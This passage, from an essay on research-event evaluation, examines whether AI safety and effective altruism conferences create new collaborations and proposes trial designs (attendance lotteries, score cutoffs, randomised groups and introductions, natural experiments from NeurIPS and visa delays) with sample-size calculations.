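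How much the delay matters depends on how soon an organiser expects new safety papers to stop being useful. Suppose an organiser thinks that each year brings a 30% chance of changes that make later safety papers useless. A paper that appears three years after the workshop then keeps 0.7³, or 34%, of its expected value, while one that appears after six months keeps about 84%. With a 3% chance each year, the figures are 91% and 98%, so the delay hardly matters. This calculation is too simple because it assumes that papers become useless all at once, but it shows why two organisers with the same evidence about conferences could reasonably plan different events.

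AI safety researchers may also work faster than political scientists. They often post papers online before a journal or conference accepts them, and the Harvard scientists prepared joint applications in about five weeks when they had a deadline. People who already work together can benefit even sooner, as some of the chemists seem to have done when flights became cheaper. An organiser who expects very fast AI progress has reason to offer small grants with short deadlines, leave time for existing teams to meet and invite employers with jobs to fill. Introducing students who may write papers together in 2029 makes more sense under the slower forecasts.

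### Arguments over size and value for money

Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, has suggested that very large conferences may be a poor way to form new relationships. He thinks that people can easily exchange ideas online once they know each other, but that the internet is worse at introducing strangers and building trust. He advises gathering people who share interests but have not met, and then making them mix, for example by having them queue for a buffet or sit together on a bus. At a big conference, people may just spend time with friends. They are also unlikely to run into the same stranger twice, and Clancy suspects that many relationships need two or three brief encounters to start.

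The networking party and Scialog results fit most of Clancy's advice. But a conference of more than 4,000 political scientists seems to have produced about as many extra collaborations per person as a symposium of 402 people. This is only weak evidence against Clancy's view that small meetings do better, because the two studies differ in many other ways. An organiser could also follow his advice at a large conference by putting people in the same small group on several days.

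Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism have defended large events on the grounds that experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people but not to a single room, and that someone looking for new opportunities needs to meet a wide range of people. They considered smaller conferences but found that the cost per person did not fall enough to justify the change. One organiser said that the small retreats they had funded provided about as much value per person as EAGx conferences at almost twice the cost. Another commenter replied that those retreats were unusually expensive, at just under €1,500 a head, and that their own organisation's most expensive retreat had cost about €260. The comparison relies on the organisers' estimate of value, so it doesn't show which format causes more collaborations.

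Online conferences are cheaper, but the centre found that they led to about half as many connections per person. One of its staff said it might run all its events online if it cared only about connections per dollar. The staff member supported meeting in person because of an intuition that people are much less likely to make a big career change after an online event. No study has tested that intuition. The Scialog meetings produced nearly as many proposals online as in person, but their participants already had research posts and were not deciding whether to change careers.

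Funders have broader aims than creating co-authors. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $6.65 million over two years for FAR.AI's events, outreach and other programmes, to help build and coordinate AI safety research and governance. A meeting could serve that purpose by helping companies and governments agree on a safety standard, even if nobody there wrote a paper together. Such broad aims make it harder to say what would count as a failure. One commenter on the centre's 2023 post was uneasy about accepting a subsidised ticket without knowing how the funder thought the conference created value. The commenter suggested pausing EA Global for a year or two to try very different events.

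Another sceptical commenter suggested hiring a London pub for an evening and inviting about 100 people, which they thought would cost $2,000, roughly what EA Global then cost for one person. That is 1% of the cost per person, and the commenter was willing to bet that guests would get more than 1% of the benefit. If a conference costs $42,500 per extra collaboration, pub evenings would match it by producing one extra collaboration in every 21. But most of the guests would already live in London and could easily meet anyway, so a conference has to justify its higher cost mainly through the people who would never have come to the pub.

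## How an AI safety conference could measure its own effect

No AI safety or effective altruism conference appears to have published a randomised trial of its own effect. The nearest attempt is *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, by Fodor and Tidmarsh, two members of the organising committee for EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference held in Melbourne in September 2023. They compared the conference's attendees with people who knew the movement but did not attend. Both groups answered the same questions around the time of the conference and again six months later. The 20 numerical measures included how many friends people had in the movement and how recently they had applied for a job in it. Only donations changed significantly more in one group than the other, and Fodor and Tidmarsh attribute this to the wording of that question.

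Only 78 people completed both surveys, too few to show that the conference had no effect. A commenter calculated that a study of that size had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, and that an 80% chance would require about 200 people per group. The groups also differed at the start, when attendees reported an average of 12.9 friends in the movement and non-attendees reported 4.9. The survey did not ask about joint projects. A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team replied that much of the value probably comes from a few people who find a new role or collaborator. If one attendee in ten did, the final sample would have included about four of them.

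Funders have relied on people's own accounts of what influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys by Coefficient Giving of people in AI safety careers and promising newcomers. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that at least one of the top four influences on their careers was a programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have had the same careers anyway.

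### How many people or pairs a trial needs

Suppose a trial compares two groups of equal size, and the outcome occurs at rate *p*₁ in one and *p*₂ in the other. The number needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For the political science meeting, where 13.2% of people would have found a co-author on the programme without it and 15.6% with it, the calculation is

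7.84 × (0.132 × 0.868 + 0.156 × 0.844) ÷ 0.024² ≈ 3,350 people per group.

| Comparison | Rates | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Political science meeting, cancelled or held | 13.2% and 15.6% of people | 3,350 people |
| Harvard, different rooms or same room | 0.16% and 0.28% of pairs | 24,000 pairs |
| Harvard, same clinical area only | 0.38% and 1.3% of pairs | 1,500 pairs |
| Well-matched pairs, without or with an introduction (assumed rates) | 2% and 4% of pairs | 1,140 pairs |
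| Scialog strangers, different small groups or same one | 1.7% and 15% of pairs | 64 pairs |

The Harvard study had too few pairs to reliably detect an effect as large as the one it found (its power was about 40%). Studies with low power tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so an organiser copying the design should plan for a smaller effect.

These figures ignore the overlap between pairs. Boudreau and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error and found it made little difference. Overlap could matter more at a conference where everyone wants to work with the same few senior researchers. The last row is very rough, because 64 pairs at a rate of 1.7% would produce only about one collaboration.

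The table shows why it helps to choose promising pairs first. Most pairs at a conference have no reason to work together, so including them adds a lot of data but hardly any collaborations.

### A lottery for borderline applicants

A lottery is the most direct way to measure the effect of attending:

1. Organisers accept speakers, volunteers and the strongest applicants as usual, and turn down people who clearly don't fit.
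2. Everyone in between agrees to a follow-up and enters a draw for the remaining places.
3. Organisers record who won the draw and who came.
4. A year later, they compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners who stayed at home.

Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest trying such a lottery with about 60 applicants, half of whom would attend. A single lottery of this size would have about a 6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in political science. That chance would reach 80% only if the conference raised the share of people starting a joint project from 13% to about 44%.

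Organisers could combine several lotteries and measure a more common outcome, such as starting any new joint project within a year. If 30% of losers and 45% of winners did so (both figures are assumed), the trial would need about 160 people per group, which six events with 60 borderline applicants each would provide. If no-shows meant that winning increased attendance by 70 percentage points instead of 100, the trial would need about twice as many people.

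A molecular biologist who had attended the Australian conference objected that borderline applicants are not typical, because the most committed people would always get in and may benefit differently. The biologist suggested accepting 30 more people than the venue could hold and excluding 30 at random, but this could remove speakers and organisers. Someone replying on behalf of the study thought that excluding highly qualified people would lose too much, while another commenter thought good evidence would be worth that loss. Organisers could reduce the loss by exempting anyone with a role at the event. A borderline lottery is much more useful to an organiser deciding whether to admit more people than to a funder deciding whether the conference should exist.

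### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

Organisers who dislike lotteries can score every application and admit everyone above a fixed mark. If the cutoff is 70 out of 100, applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but only the one with 71 gets in. A sudden jump in later collaborations at 70 would be evidence that attending caused the increase. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff, but organisers can apply it to old records if they kept the scores.

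The comparison is unreliable if reviewers raise the scores of people they want to admit, so they should finish scoring before anyone sets the cutoff. An unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff would be a warning sign. The design also needs more people than a lottery, because the analysis must separate the effect of attending from that of having a higher score. If scores are evenly spread and outcomes change linearly with score, it needs four times as many people, or about 640 per group instead of 160.

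Some conferences don't admit people by a single score. According to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, the organisers look for applicants who seem most able to help each other, which depends partly on who else is coming. If staff often overrule the score, the cutoff affects attendance less and the study needs an even larger sample.

### Random rooms and discussion groups

Organisers could randomise who shares a group at the event, which avoids turning anyone away. Software could generate 1,000 schedules that meet the organisers' rules, such as keeping colleagues apart, and then pick one at random. After the event, the organisers would count how many of the pairs who started joint work had shared a group. They would then count how many of those same pairs would have shared a group under each of the other 999 schedules. If sharing a group had no effect, the real schedule's count would be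 equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it would land in the top 50 only 5% of the time.

This test is close to the one in *Catalyzing collaborations*, except that the schedule is chosen at random rather than by the organisers. The ranking accounts for the overlap between pairs, as long as the schedules include many different group arrangements.

A single 200-person workshop would probably be too small to repeat the Harvard study. With one session in rooms of about 33, it would have around a 23% chance of detecting the same effect. Groups of four are more promising. If being in the same group raised the percentage of pairs who collaborate from 1% to 4% (again assumed), the trial would need about 420 pairs who shared a group and 420 who didn't. Two rounds of 50 groups would put 600 pairs together. As at Harvard, the result would not show whether the event itself was worth attending.

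### Random introductions

Many conferences already use an app to help people find each other, and a small change would turn it into an experiment:

1. Attendees list their skills, what they want to work on and whom they already know.
2. Staff or software draw up a list of promising pairs who don't yet work together.
3. For each pair, a virtual coin toss decides whether the app suggests a meeting to both people or to neither.
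4. Organisers keep the whole list, including the pairs they did not introduce, and check later which pairs started joint work.

The pairs without an introduction show how many well-matched pairs would have found each other anyway. With the assumed rates of 2% and 4%, the trial needs 2,280 pairs. A 1,500-person conference would need about three pairs per person, and the app would show one or two of them. A 200-person workshop would need 23 pairs per person, which is too many to follow up. If each attendee received five suggestions, three workshops of that size would provide enough pairs.

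The assumed rates may be optimistic. If only half of the suggested pairs met and the other half gained nothing, the rate would rise from 2% to 3%, and the trial would need about 3,800 pairs per group. Among the Harvard scientists in the same clinical area, only 0.38% of those in different rooms applied together, well below the 2% assumed here.

Helping conference attendees find contacts may also affect their jobs. *Interventions for improving professional networking for women* (2021) reports a randomised trial, at an information technology conference, of help with locating diverse contacts and information. Women who received this help met 57% more new contacts than women who did not, and their odds of changing jobs were 1.6 times as high. Men did not benefit. The setting is closer to an AI safety conference than the LinkedIn experiments are, but a change of job is not always an improvement,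 and the result needs repeating. If 10% of women would change jobs without help, odds 1.6 times as high would mean about 15% with it, and a new trial would need roughly 660 women per group to detect this difference.

Random introductions are probably the best of the four designs to start with, because they cost little and nobody loses a place at the conference. Like random groups, though, they don't measure the effect of the conference as a whole.

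### What to record, and for how long

Organisers should choose one main outcome before the event, so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. Other outcomes can help explain the main result.

| Outcome | When to check | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two people met | One week | App records and a short survey |
| Joint projects started or dropped | 3, 6 and 12 months | Survey of both people |
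| Joint grant applications | 6 and 12 months | Funders' records |
| Joint preprints and papers | 1, 2 and 4 years | Public databases |
| New jobs | 6, 12 and 24 months | Public profiles and employers |
| All joint projects, with anyone | Same dates | Surveys and public databases |

Trials elsewhere follow people in similar ways. *Testing a small and early intervention* (Boda, Elmer and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned Swiss students to small groups two months before university began, then asked about their friendships six times. *Small Group Interactions and Social Networks*, a registered trial at London Business School, plans to track job offers and earnings after graduation.

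Inviting people to propose joint projects can provide an early measure of collaboration. Weber (2026) does this in a trial of networking groups for business grant recipients. All participants can submit an idea for working together, and 20 winners chosen at random receive extra money. An AI safety conference could offer small project grants in the same way, as long as people in both the treatment and control groups could apply. The money might itself create projects, so the trial would measure the effect of introductions when funding is available.

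It is harder to find out what people would have done instead. With a lottery, organisers can look at what the losers go on to do. With the other designs, they can ask attendees before the event what they expect to work on over the next six months and whether they have a partner for it. Answers given afterwards are less reliable, because someone who enjoyed the conference may give it too much credit.

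Missing answers can also bias a well-designed evaluation. In the Australian survey, 42% of people dropped out between the first round and the second, despite reminders and a donation to a charity of their choice. If people with good news are more likely to reply, the conference will look more effective than it was. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest putting the first survey in the registration form and refunding part of the ticket price to people who complete the last one. Public records of papers and jobs can fill in the outcomes of many people who still don't reply. Their evaluation cost about A$10,000, including staff time.

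### Displacement and spillovers

Randomly introducing pairs can make a conference look useful even if it creates no additional projects. As with the Harvard rooms, a project between two people whom the app introduced may replace one between a pair it left out. To detect this, organisers also need to randomise which attendees receive any introductions, then compare the two groups' average total of joint projects per person, counting projects with anyone inside or outside the conference. This requires far more people than randomising pairs, as the political science calculation shows.

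Even comparing people misses some displacement, because one attendee may gain a partner whom another loses. Organisers of several events could arrange introductions for a quarter of attendees at some events and three quarters at others, choosing at random. If attendees without introductions did worse at the events with more introductions, that would suggest displacement. If they did better, the benefits probably spread, for example because people introduced their new contacts to their friends. This trial would need many events, so a series like EAGx could run it more easily than a single annual workshop.

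To measure a conference's effect on jobs, organisers have to ask employers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of such programmes, distinguishes whether the participant would have reached the same position anyway from whether the employer would have found someone else. None of the programmes it covers has published evidence on what the employer would have done. The closest example is from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which reported 15 hires of people the employer was not otherwise considering, though the employer might still have hired someone just as good. Conference organisers could ask employers who their second choice was, how much worse they expected that person to be, and whether they would have left the post empty. They could then check what the second choice did next.

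### Fairness and privacy

A conference with more suitable applicants than places has to turn some of them away even without a lottery. NeurIPS (2026), which runs one of the largest machine learning conferences, partly randomised the order of its waiting list, citing fairness. Losing a lottery may also hurt less than a rejection that feels like a judgement of the applicant. In *Solidarity for those rejected from EA Global*, a commenter who had worked on the events stresses that a rejection does not measure whether someone is good at effective altruism. A lottery would make that easier to believe. A lottery for places is much harder to defend when the venue has empty seats, but organisers could then raffle travel grants instead.

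Disappointment can also distort the result. If losing discourages people and they leave the field, the gap between winners and losers will include that harm, and the conference will look more useful than it would if compared with holding no conference.

Organisers can randomise introductions without giving anyone less help. If the app would normally suggest five people, it can pick five at random from ten good matches.

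Records of who met whom can be sensitive, especially if an attendee is looking for a job and their current employer is also there. Boudreau and colleagues told applicants in advance that they would study the symposium and collect data on who interacted. In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, reviewers and authors have to opt in, and random strings replace everyone's name. A conference could do the same if it asks for consent before the draw. It should also avoid publishing tables with small counts, since readers in a small field could probably identify the only two people who changed jobs after an introduction.

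### Lotteries, split sites and visas

Researchers may be able to use an existing lottery instead of waiting for a new trial. In October 2024, after demand exceeded expectations, NeurIPS (2024) switched to a random registration lottery for people without accepted papers. Winners and losers should have been alike before the draw, and two years of later papers are now available. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two groups. It would require the list of everyone who entered and have to account for losers who later got in by another route.

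NeurIPS 2026 offers another opportunity, because it is being held in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Authors stated which city they preferred. If a site filled up, a partly random process decided who presented there, and NeurIPS's *Author Registration* page says that authors can't switch sites. Two authors who asked for Paris might therefore have ended up together or on different continents partly by chance. Researchers would need the preference forms and the rules of the draw, because NeurIPS also considered people's needs when assigning sites.

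Even this might be too small. If sharing a site had the same effect per pair as the political science meeting, a study would need about 14 million pairs in each group, as many as there are among 5,300 people. Comparing only authors who work on similar topics, such as AI safety, could make the study feasible.

Other parts of the conference are less useful. According to NeurIPS, almost all of the 102 workshops got the city their organisers wanted, so a comparison between workshop sites would compare people who chose different sites. The waiting lists for Sydney and Atlanta may not work as lotteries either, because NeurIPS later reopened registration there to everyone. In 2025, the conference had sites in San Diego and Mexico City, and authors could also present at the affiliated EurIPS meeting in Copenhagen. Authors chose whether to give this extra talk, so it was not randomly assigned.

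ACM CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, may have accidentally created a cutoff for measuring the effect of attending. On 4 March 2026 it began putting non-presenters on a waiting list, which it closed three weeks later with about 400 people on it. Non-presenters who registered on 3 March could be compared with those who tried to register on 5 March, if few of the second group eventually got in.

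Visa problems are an imperfect natural experiment because officials may refuse people who have less money or less secure jobs, and both could affect later collaboration. A better comparison would be between people from the same country who applied at the same time but received their visas either just before or just after the conference. The Logic's *Researchers still waiting on visas* describes delays before the 2018 NeurIPS meeting in Montreal, which was long enough ago to study the applicants' later careers.

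Travel bans by employers raise a similar problem. More than two dozen speakers cancelled their trips to a biophysics meeting in February 2025 because of restrictions on US government employees, according to Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance*. The restrictions were unrelated to the speakers' interest in collaborating, but any budget or job cuts at the same agencies could also have reduced their joint work.

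People who cancel for ordinary reasons are easier to find. At least 216 people cancelled their tickets in one year, according to a comment on *EA Global admissions bar*. Like the computer scientists who declined invitations to Dagstuhl, these people had passed the same selection as the attendees. But one person might cancel because they fell ill, and another because they found a job and no longer need the conference. Organisers could ask people why they cancelled and compare attendees only with those whose reason had nothing to do with their work.
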